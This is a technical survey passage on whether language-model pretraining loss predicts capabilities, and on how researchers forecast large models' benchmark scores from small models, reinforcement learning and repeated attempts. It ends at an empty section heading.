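The model size at which an ability appears depends on how much text the models are trained on. Suppose an ability appears once loss falls below a hypothetical threshold of 2.1 nats. Under the loss formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 32 billion parameters crosses that threshold after about 140 billion tokens, and one with 6 billion after about 820 billion. A model with 1.5 billion never crosses it, because its size keeps its loss above 2.12 however much text it is trained on. Training all three on 300 billion tokens would therefore suggest that the ability appears somewhere between 6 and 32 billion parameters, while training them on a trillion would suggest between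 1.5 and 6 billion.

Nobody has a good explanation of why the four tasks share a threshold. They differ in language, answer format and prompt style. The exam format can't be the reason, because RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with a few solved examples in the prompt, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty separates the two groups of tasks. A model can find the answer to a RACE question in the article supplied, but it must already know the answer to an MMLU question. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why scores on school arithmetic and professional exams start to improve at the same loss. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer.

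### Predicting one loss from another

The relation is easier to write down when both sides of it are losses. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, fitted what they call a shifted power law:

L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is a model's loss on the kind of text it trained on. L₁ is its loss on another body of text or on the correct answers of a benchmark (the task loss). E₀ and E₁ are the floors that L₀ and L₁ would approach if a developer kept adding parameters and training text of the original kind. The "shift" is the subtraction of these floors. The researchers first estimate the floors from ordinary scaling laws, then fit K and κ.

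The exponent κ determines whether the same reduction in L₀ lowers the other loss more early in training, when L₀ is far above its floor, or later, when it is closer. For example, with K = 1, an early improvement might take L₀ from 1.0 to 0.8 nats above the floor, and a late one from 0.4 to 0.2. If κ = 1, both lower the other loss by 0.2. If κ = 1.5, the early improvement lowers it by 0.28 and the late one by 0.16. If κ = 0.5, the early improvement lowers it by 0.11 and the late one by 0.19.

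Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of six datasets. The law still predicted well for models with 3.3 billion parameters and about twenty times the training compute. When they trained on web text with little code and tested on code, κ was above 1, so further improvement on English helped less and less with code. On benchmarks, κ was often below 1, so task loss fell faster as pretraining loss approached its floor. They suspect that tests such as ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, depend on uncommon parts of the training text that only larger or longer-trained models learn to predict.

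For a given dataset, models of every size and training length fell close to one curve, so two models with the same L₀ should have nearly the same L₁. This holds only if parameters and training text trade off at the same rate on both kinds of test. If extra parameters helped with code much more than with prose, while extra text helped with both equally, a large model and a small model trained for longer could have the same loss on prose but different losses on code.

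The usual loss formula, with separate penalties for size and data, doesn't keep its form when a shifted power law is applied to it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used a version that combines the two penalties before raising them to a power:

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

If this version is right, and the same law connects the training losses of different datasets, the best model size for a given compute budget doesn't depend on what the text is about. They found that this was roughly true of their six datasets, one of which was entirely code.

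Each dataset had its own curve, though. Even when two web mixtures were fairly similar, a model trained on the first approached a higher minimum loss on the second than a model trained directly on the second. A developer could therefore minimize loss on the first mixture and still have avoidable loss on the second.

### Which ingredients move the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a training recipe determine its curve. They changed one part at a time, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models and the rest from models they trained themselves, which had 59 to 420 million parameters and used either the Llama or Mamba architecture. Llama is a transformer, the standard design built around attention, while Mamba is a state-space model,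 which carries information forward in a running internal state.

Changing the pretraining text moved the curve a long way, except that removing duplicates from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, did not move it. Changing the tokenizer moved it moderately. Replacing Llama with Mamba hardly moved it, even though the two designs process text very differently. Model size, the length of text the model could process at once, the learning rate, its schedule and a standard regularisation setting had negligible effects.

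These experiments measured task loss, which is not the same as a benchmark score. Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, followed the law on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, two science tests, yet never beat chance on either. Two models can therefore have the same loss on the right answers before either can pick them out, and their later accuracy also depends on the probabilities they assign to the wrong answers. The range of optimisation settings was also narrow. Runs with Adam, an older optimiser, mostly failed to converge, and the researchers left them out. They mention one possible exception to their result, a 2024 experiment by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

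### Repeated and rewritten text

Developers who run short of fresh text now reuse what they have, which gives another route to a given loss. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus, Dolma-3. In some runs each document appeared once. In others they repeated the sample, up to 64 times in all, or added paraphrases written by a small language model in the style of questions, FAQs or tables. They extended the loss formula to

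L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

where D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and η the worth of one of these compared with a fresh token. η shrinks as D′ grows. With their fitted values for repetition, a 600-million-parameter model that reads 12 billion tokens four times should reach about the same loss as one that reads 37 billion tokens once. The first has processed 48 billion tokens in total but has met only a third as much distinct text.

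When Qin and colleagues plotted average accuracy on five tests against validation loss, models trained on repeated text and models trained on paraphrases fell on the same curve. On tests that were too hard for such small models, including GSM8K and HumanEval, they measured the loss on the reference answer instead and found the same thing. Averages can hide a gain on one test that offsets a loss on another. The paraphrases are still an interesting case because they changed the style of the training text considerably, but they came from the same documents, so the facts stayed roughly the same.

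### The perplexity-capability correspondence

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues (2026) named this pattern "perplexity-capability correspondence". It means that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, as long as the mix of pretraining data stays fixed. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, choosing the training settings at random and, in some experiments, the network's depth and width too. On each of six multiple-choice tests, the models fell along a single, sometimes noisy, curve relating performance to perplexity.

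The curve can have any shape, and Lourie and colleagues state that it need not be monotonic. Correspondence requires only that models with equal loss have equal scores, not that lower loss brings higher scores. A task with inverse scaling could satisfy it perfectly. For example, every model at a loss of 2.5 might score 60%, and every model at 2.3 might score 50%.

If two network designs follow the same curve from loss to capability, researchers can compare them by the compute each needs to reach a given loss. A design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every point on the curve with less compute, whatever the curve's shape. Lourie and colleagues applied this to an old dispute over whether a transformer should normalise its internal signals before or after each block of computation. They checked that both designs followed the same trend on several tests, then compared the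 compute needed to reach a given loss, and favoured normalising before. They note that the method can't help in choosing training text, because changing the text changes the curve.

Lourie and colleagues describe the correspondence as holding across changes in "scale, hyperparameters, architecture, and even the tokenizer", and cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues for this. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the tokenizer had a moderate effect, and that even changing how it marked the beginning and end of a text shifted the curve. Part of the disagreement might be about units, since a loss averaged over tokens depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. Lourie and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring bits per character, but all their runs used one tokenizer, so they can't show whether curves for different tokenizers would coincide in those units. For now, it is safer to hold the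 tokenizer constant when comparing models by loss.

Small models' matching scores on hard tests are also weak evidence that equal loss means equal ability, because models that are all guessing get the same score at any loss. Du and colleagues' models with up to 6 billion parameters were still near chance on MMLU after as many as 500 billion tokens, so models with 268 million parameters are almost certainly guessing. Most of the evidence therefore comes from easier tests, such as ARC-Easy.

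### Equal loss, unequal results after finetuning

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. The paper used artificial text from generators with known probabilities, such as a random grammar, so the lowest possible loss was known exactly. The researchers trained transformers with 2 to 730 million parameters to fill in a missing token, continuing until the loss was very close to this minimum. They then tested the models on classification tasks, such as identifying a hidden grammatical category. For this they mainly used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations while the model stays frozen.

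At nearly equal loss, larger models did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text. The researchers also trained a 235-million-parameter model with an extra objective intended to make it less useful for other tasks without changing its predictions. The table compares it with a normally trained model of the same size and with an imaginary model whose internal representation consists only of the correct probabilities.

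| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Spoiled training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of probabilities has the best possible loss and the worst results.

The proposed explanation is flatness, meaning how slowly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Many settings of the parameters give the minimum loss. The parameters keep moving slightly after training reaches one of these settings, because each batch of text is a random sample. The researchers proved, under some assumptions, that these small movements carry the model towards flatter settings with the same loss. On another task, the normally trained model had a curvature of 8.0 (lower is flatter) and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled one had 19.3 and 50.2%.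 A larger network can reproduce any smaller one inside itself, so its flattest solution should be at least as flat as the smaller network's.

A toy language of matched brackets shows why flatness might help. A network can predict a missing bracket perfectly either by using two neurons to count opening and closing brackets or by fitting the right answers with many random features. The counting network can also classify new strings as balanced or unbalanced, and the researchers proved that, in this setting, the flattest solution has features that transfer to this second task.

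All these differences appeared after someone had trained a probe or finetuned the model, and near the minimum loss they could hardly have appeared any other way. If two models both give exactly the right probability to every token, they are interchangeable for anyone who only prompts them with text of that kind. They can still compute those probabilities differently, and a probe or finetuning reveals this. Real language models are far from the minimum loss, so two models with the same average loss can make different predictions, as in the prose and code example at the start. The result is therefore compatible with the curves from Du and colleagues, who make much the same point in reply.

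*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* describes a finding by Tay and colleagues that, after finetuning, a deep, narrow transformer outperforms a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss. Du and colleagues cite a similar result for different architectures, such as the ordinary transformer and the Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only part of the network. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture hardly mattered, but they tested their models without finetuning, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

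The vision experiments by Abnar and colleagues, in which accuracy on new tasks levelled off as upstream accuracy rose, address the question even less directly. An image classifier trained on one set of labels can't answer in another set until it is given labelled examples, so every result involved some adaptation. The experiments also measured upstream accuracy instead of loss, and many of the new tasks used unfamiliar kinds of images. The results are good evidence that gains on one distribution can stop producing gains on another, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues also saw between English and code.

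Finetuning can even reverse the order of two models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo, an open model with one billion parameters, pretrained on 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. They argue that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to any later change. In contrast, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* found that longer training tended to produce flatter solutions and better transfer. Unlike OLMo, however, its artificial-text models had already reached their minimum loss, so the two results may describe different phases of training.

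Isik and colleagues' translation experiments, in which BLEU sometimes fell while the task loss improved, also involved finetuning. They varied the amount and the languages of the pretraining text and the size of the finetuning set, using models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. To describe how well the pretraining text suited a translation task, they defined an alignment score:

A = P₁P₂ + 0.7P₁ + 0.8P₂

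P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. For English to French, a half-and-half mixture scores 1 and English alone scores 0.7. At a score of 1, translation quality rose roughly as a power of the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. At 0.7, it sometimes did not follow this law, whether measured by BLEU, ROUGE or COMET. One likely reason for the mismatch between task loss and translation quality is that the loss is measured on each word given the correct preceding words, whereas a real translation continues from the model's own earlier words, including its mistakes. When the finetuning set was large enough, pretraining made little difference.

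### Runs that differ only by chance

Models may differ in ability even when their data, size and design all match. In Zhao and colleagues' *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, some runs succeeded and others failed, though they differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The seed also partly determined when Baherwani and colleagues' models made their jump. A single skill may affect too few tokens to show in the average loss, so two runs can have equal losses even when only one has the skill.

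Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used several seeds, and their checkpoints stayed on one curve. The results probably differ because some tests need more skills than others. Suppose each run has an even chance of having learned each skill in a test, independently of the others. On a test of one skill, half the runs score 0% and half score 100%. On a test that draws equally on 100 skills, the standard deviation between runs is five percentage points. Lourie and colleagues fixed their seeds, so their experiments provide little evidence about this kind of variation. A developer has less reason to trust the loss when assessing one particular ability, such as a dangerous one, than when assessing a broad average.

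### What has to stay constant

The next table sorts the results by what differed between models of equal loss.

| What differed | Tested directly | Tested after finetuning or with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and amount of text | Same scores (Du and colleagues) | Larger models better by 2 to 7 points at minimal loss (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*) |
| Repeated or paraphrased text | Same average scores (Qin and colleagues) | – |
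| Architecture | Nearly the same task loss (Mayilvahanan and colleagues) | Deep, narrow networks better (Tay and colleagues) |
| Training method | Same task loss under ordinary settings (Mayilvahanan and colleagues) | About 7 points worse after deliberate spoiling (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*) |
| Random seed | Same task loss on average, but single skills can differ | – |
| Tokenizer | Moderate change in task loss (Mayilvahanan and colleagues) | – |
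| Pretraining text | Large change in task loss (Mayilvahanan and colleagues) | – |

So loss is a good proxy for ability when the models share their pretraining text and tokenizer, the evaluator prompts them directly, and the test covers many skills. Under these conditions, the models can differ in size, training length and ordinary design choices.

The theory that models learn separate skills in order of usefulness would explain why the text matters so much, since the text determines how useful each skill is. Models of any size trained on the same text would learn the same skills in the same sequence, and a given loss would correspond to a given point in that sequence, which would be different for different text. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that removing duplicates changed nothing while switching corpora changed a lot.

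The published models that most people compare share almost none of these conditions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text. The models came from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six kinds of post-training. The paper compared this ranking with the models' results on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge, and found an average rank correlation of 0.36. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, and only 0.25 on competition programming.

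Measuring loss on more relevant text did not solve the problem. An existing method that measures loss on expert solutions, giving more weight to the tokens the expert was confident about, reached only 0.33. Patel and colleagues reached 0.81 by combining many statistics of how a model predicts an expert's solution, such as how often its first choice matches the expert's on rare words. They had to learn the combination from models' scores on other benchmarks, so the method still depends on downstream testing.

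## Forecasting tests: predicting a large model's scores from small ones

A developer planning an expensive training run wants to know beforehand what the model will score. Loss follows a formula, and models trained on the same text usually have similar scores at the same loss, so a few small models should in principle be enough to predict a large model's scores. Researchers have been testing this idea since at least 2023. It works well for averages over many tasks and less well for single benchmarks.

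A forecast is a stricter test than a curve fitted afterwards. Someone who already has the large model's score can choose a formula that passes near it, and a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of scores. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same small models, one with two adjustable numbers and one with six. The six-number formula fitted better, explaining 99.3% of the variation in scores compared with 98.6%. But on larger models left out of the fit, its average relative error was 2.7%, compared with 2.0% for the two-number formula.

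Most published forecasts are backtests like this one. The researchers train the large model too, leave its score out of the fit so that it can't influence the curve, and check how close the prediction comes. But they can still choose which tasks and formulas to report after seeing the results. Writing down the prediction before the large model exists prevents this.

### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

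The best-known prediction of that kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, using the law

−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

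The law predicts the average of the logarithms of the pass rates, which doesn't determine the headline score. A model that solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10% has an average pass rate of 50%, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a model that solves both problems in 30% of attempts. The law also requires pass rates above zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. The law therefore couldn't have predicted when models would start to solve problems that the small ones never solved.

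OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Earlier models' scores on the task had fallen as the models grew, so extrapolating from them would have given the wrong forecast.

A year later Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge. According to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Meta first predicted the loss on the correct answers from training compute, then predicted accuracy from that loss. This two-step method became the usual approach.

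### The two-step method

Bhagia and colleagues give both steps as formulas. The first has the same form as the loss scaling law, but L is now the task loss, measured per byte of the correct answer so that the choice of tokenizer matters less:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The second step turns this loss into accuracy through an S-curve:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets its steepness, and a and b set its height and position. The researchers fit these constants separately for each benchmark.

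For PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Bhagia and colleagues' rounded constants for the first step are A = 405.66, α = 0.40, B = 10.16, β = 0.15 and E = 0.72. Their first target was a 6.9-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. Adding the size penalty of 0.047 and the data penalty of 0.131 to E gives a predicted task loss of 0.898. For the second step, a = −0.46, k = 5.03, L₀ = 0.96 and b = 1.00, which gives a predicted accuracy of 80.6%. Their own forecast, which used unrounded constants, was 0.8 points off.

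The steeper the second curve, the more an error in the first step changes the predicted accuracy. On PIQA, predicting a loss that is 0.02 too high would lower the predicted accuracy by about one point. On HellaSwag, where k is 12.74, the same error near the middle of the curve would lower it by more than four points.

### Averages and single benchmarks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used loss on general web text as the intermediate quantity. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets, and found that the average error rate over 17 tasks followed

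error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. From models that together took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value. On the other two datasets the relative errors were 0.14% and 2.94%.

The 0.05% error was partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues removed one 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit, the error rose to 10.64%. They had also chosen tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored ten or more points above chance, which excluded hard tests such as MMLU.

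Their predictions for individual tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag the relative error ranged from 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. If a model's true error rate were 30%, a relative error of 82% would mean a prediction of about 55% or 5%. Averaging hides these errors because some predictions are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and typically about eight points, the average would typically be off by about two points. Such forecasts are therefore more reliable for overall quality than for a particular skill. Lourie, Hu and Cho's later reanalysis found that only a minority of the individual tasks followed a predictable trend.

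Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on each task separately. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mix of text as their two targets, OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training all 16 took about 1% of the compute used for the two targets. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, the forecasts were within about two points for both targets. On the other four tasks (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA), the average error was 6.9 points and the largest was 11.1.

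Noise separates these two groups better than difficulty does. ARC-Easy is among the tasks with large misses, even though its questions are relatively easy. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model. Tasks with larger fluctuations also had larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks. The number of questions matters too, because no formula can reliably predict a score more closely than the test can measure it. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so at 50% accuracy chance alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions.

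The forecasts also depended on the question format. Bhagia and colleagues scored each option separately and took the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Small models stayed at chance in that format, so their scores did not indicate when the targets' scores would rise. The rise came suddenly, after about 70,000 training steps for the smaller target and 20,000 for the larger. To predict MMLU scores in this format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the first half of the smaller target's training and the first quarter of the larger one's. Their predictions were then within half a point, but by that stage the developer has already paid for much of the run.

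### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, leave out the intermediate loss. Their law is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted for each benchmark. It resembles OpenAI's law for GPT-4, except that OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem before averaging, while Krajewski and colleagues average first and so predict the headline score itself.

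This formula alone produces an S-curve. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 0.05, five successive tenfold increases in compute would raise the score to about 0.15, 0.30, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.74.

The law holds only for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which Krajewski and colleagues set at 20. The ratio matters because models trained with about the same compute can differ in accuracy, as Gopher and Chinchilla did on MMLU. For other ratios, they replace the right-hand side with separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D), A/N^α + B/D^β. This version's predictions for their held-out models were off by 1.8 points on average.

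They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the law to the runs that used less compute, and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. They argue that the two-step method compounds errors because any error in the predicted loss carries into the second formula, which adds its own.

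Bhagia and colleagues' results for their 7-billion-parameter target show that this can happen, but also that the errors sometimes cancel.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
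| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a single step and reached the opposite conclusion. The single step did worse than two steps on four of eight tasks, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula's predictions did not depend on model size. But their single formula had seven adjustable numbers and was fitted to only 16 finished models, and the smaller target model took about 80 times the compute of the largest of these. Krajewski and colleagues had two adjustable numbers and many more runs, and they extrapolated much less far. These differences probably explain the disagreement better than the number of steps does. Two steps do have one practical advantage, since the second can use checkpoints from the middle of training, of which Bhagia and colleagues had about 1,400.

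The direct law also has limits. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, and they report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes backtests that predicted pass rates directly from pretraining compute. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, but became unreliable when it included only smaller ones.

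### What the average loss leaves out

A forecast based on average loss lacks some of the information that determines accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues tried to restore some of it by replacing the loss on the correct answer with a measure that also counts the probabilities of the wrong options, which partly decide whether the model gets a question right. When they used true values instead of forecasts, the average relative error in predicted accuracy was 2.75% with this measure and 3.6% with the task loss. They could forecast the measure about as accurately as the task loss, but its values fall in such a narrow range that small errors in forecasting it became large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a change of 0.04 nats separated guessing from 83% accuracy. The combined predictions were therefore worse on average than those based on the task loss.

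In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy instead of using a fixed formula. The network takes a model's accuracy at checkpoints from the first fifth of its training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens of ordinary text, and predicts accuracy over the rest of the run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-curve from loss to accuracy. The logistic laws had the larger error even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. The network also picked the better of two training runs 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic laws.

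Most of that gain comes from the model's past accuracy. When Hu and colleagues removed all information about loss, the network kept about 90% of its advantage. Individual token probabilities supplied the other 10%, while average probabilities added nothing. Averaging therefore hides some useful information, but a model's past scores are a much better guide to its future scores. The comparison also put the logistic laws at a disadvantage, because Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task to runs on 24 different bodies of text, and the relation between loss and accuracy shifts when the text changes. They also predicted the rest of a run from its beginning, so their method doesn't help a developer who has yet to start the large run.

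Going beyond the average helps more with the proxy metrics from Patel and colleagues, which measure how a model predicts the tokens of an expert's solution. Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. Over ten benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points with a proxy metric, 5.9 with loss on general text and 5.5 with compute alone. The proxy metrics had the smallest error on only five of the ten. On ARC-Easy, the forecast from loss was off by 0.1 points and the forecast from the proxy by 4.9.

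Patel and colleagues also used the proxies to choose training text. They trained very small models on 25 candidate datasets and predicted which dataset in each pair would produce the better one-billion-parameter model. Predictions based on how often the expert's token was among the small model's five most probable tokens were right for more than 85% of the pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Testing small models on the benchmarks themselves would require roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. Models too weak to answer the questions can evidently still differ in how well they predict the tokens of a correct solution, and loss on general text mixes this with how well they predict everything else.

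A benchmark average also discards information, because it treats every question alike. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, instead used the test designers' formula, in which success depends on the language model's ability θ and on each question's difficulty and sharpness. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

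θ = m·log C + n

The constants m and n differ between training recipes. Putting this ability back into the formula for each question and averaging gives the predicted benchmark score. (Observational scaling laws look for similar hidden abilities in the scores of models that other developers have already published.)

Truong and colleagues used models trained on five datasets to estimate the difficulty and sharpness of 37,682 questions. They then needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate the ability of models trained on 20 other datasets. When they forecast which of two datasets would give the better large model, their method beat the two-step method on four benchmarks and did about as well on three. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They attribute the failures to the questions in those benchmarks, which are so alike in difficulty and sharpness that each provides little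 information about ability.

The method also used answers to ARC-Easy alone to predict how scores on ARC-Challenge would rise. Average loss and average accuracy can't be used this way without another fit, because they contain no information about how hard the questions are. But the method can't be used on a new benchmark until someone has collected answers from other models to estimate the difficulty of its questions.

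### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Most of these forecasts predict a model's scores at the end of pretraining, before developers apply post-training such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams in 2023, the model did equally well on average before and after post-training, so a forecast of the pretrained model's exam scores was also a reasonable forecast of the finished model's. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

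In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The aim is no longer to predict human text, so a model can get much better at mathematics without its loss on general text improving. Khatri and colleagues describe its progress with the law

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from training, and R₀ is its value at the start. C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone, and C_mid is the amount that produces half of the total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve, and A is the ceiling on R.

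The ceiling depends on the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Both runs used the same 8-billion-parameter model, so pretraining loss can't explain the difference. Small trials can also make the wrong recipe look better. For example, two recipes might both start at 0.30 with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.52 and gets halfway there in 1,000 hours of computing, while the other has a ceiling of 0.61 but takes 5,000 hours to get halfway. The first leads by 0.45 to 0.39 after 2,000 hours, but the second leads by 0.59 to 0.52 after 80,000.

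Khatri and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extending the curve to 100,000. The later results followed the predicted curve closely. The researchers repeated the test with a larger model, fitting the law to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending the curve to 45,000.

In this work, the pass rate on held-out problems replaces the loss on text as the upstream metric, and it is plotted against reinforcement-learning compute. It serves the same purpose as held-out loss in pretraining because the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems. The downstream metric is a separate benchmark, such as the AIME mathematics competition, where scores also rose steadily. Pretraining affects the formula only indirectly, through the starting point R₀ and any influence the base model has on the ceiling.

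*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares Khatri and colleagues' law with a simpler one, in which the pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both explain more than 99% of the variation in the runs used for fitting, although only the first levels off. Predictions at up to twice the compute of those runs were highly reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Patel and colleagues also used their proxy metrics to forecast the post-training of an OLMo model at up to nearly twice the compute. All these forecasts cover a two- or threefold increase in compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousandfold increase.

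*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses total training compute as its upstream quantity and treats successful prediction as the main purpose of a scaling law. It argues that such laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. One difficulty is that the training data change as the model learns. Pretraining text is fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and it learns nothing from problems that it always solves or never solves.

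### Extra computation at answer time

Developers can also raise scores without any further training, by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. It would outscore a model that solves the problem 40% of the time but gets one attempt, even though the second model may well have the lower pretraining loss. A forecast of the score therefore has to specify the number of attempts as well as the training compute.

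Krajewski and colleagues extended their direct law to include both:

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

In this version α and β are negative, because more compute and more attempts both bring Q closer to one. The last term allows extra attempts to help better-trained models more, as they observed. They fitted the formula to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts. On held-out results with more attempts or more training compute, its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average.

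The benefit of extra attempts also depends on the mix of questions. A model with a 50% chance of solving a question on each attempt will almost certainly solve it within ten attempts, but a model with a 1% chance will still fail 90% of the time. The benchmark average therefore rises quickly at first, then slowly as the hardest questions remain unsolved. Truong and colleagues applied their question-by-question method to 12 models and 120 questions. With only 50 attempts per question, it predicted success at larger numbers of attempts better than the usual calculation in nearly every case.

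In these curves, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. A computer can find the successful attempt when the task is to write a program and there are good tests for it, but with a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, someone still has to work out which of the 20 answers to believe.

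## Surveys of many tasks: how often scores rise steadily, stall or fall

Most forecasting studies cover a dozen or so benchmarks. Measuring how common smooth improvement is requires a large collection of tasks, including those whose scores don't improve smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) uses the results that Gadre and colleagues published for their models on 46 tasks. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks, or 39%.

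### Six kinds of curve

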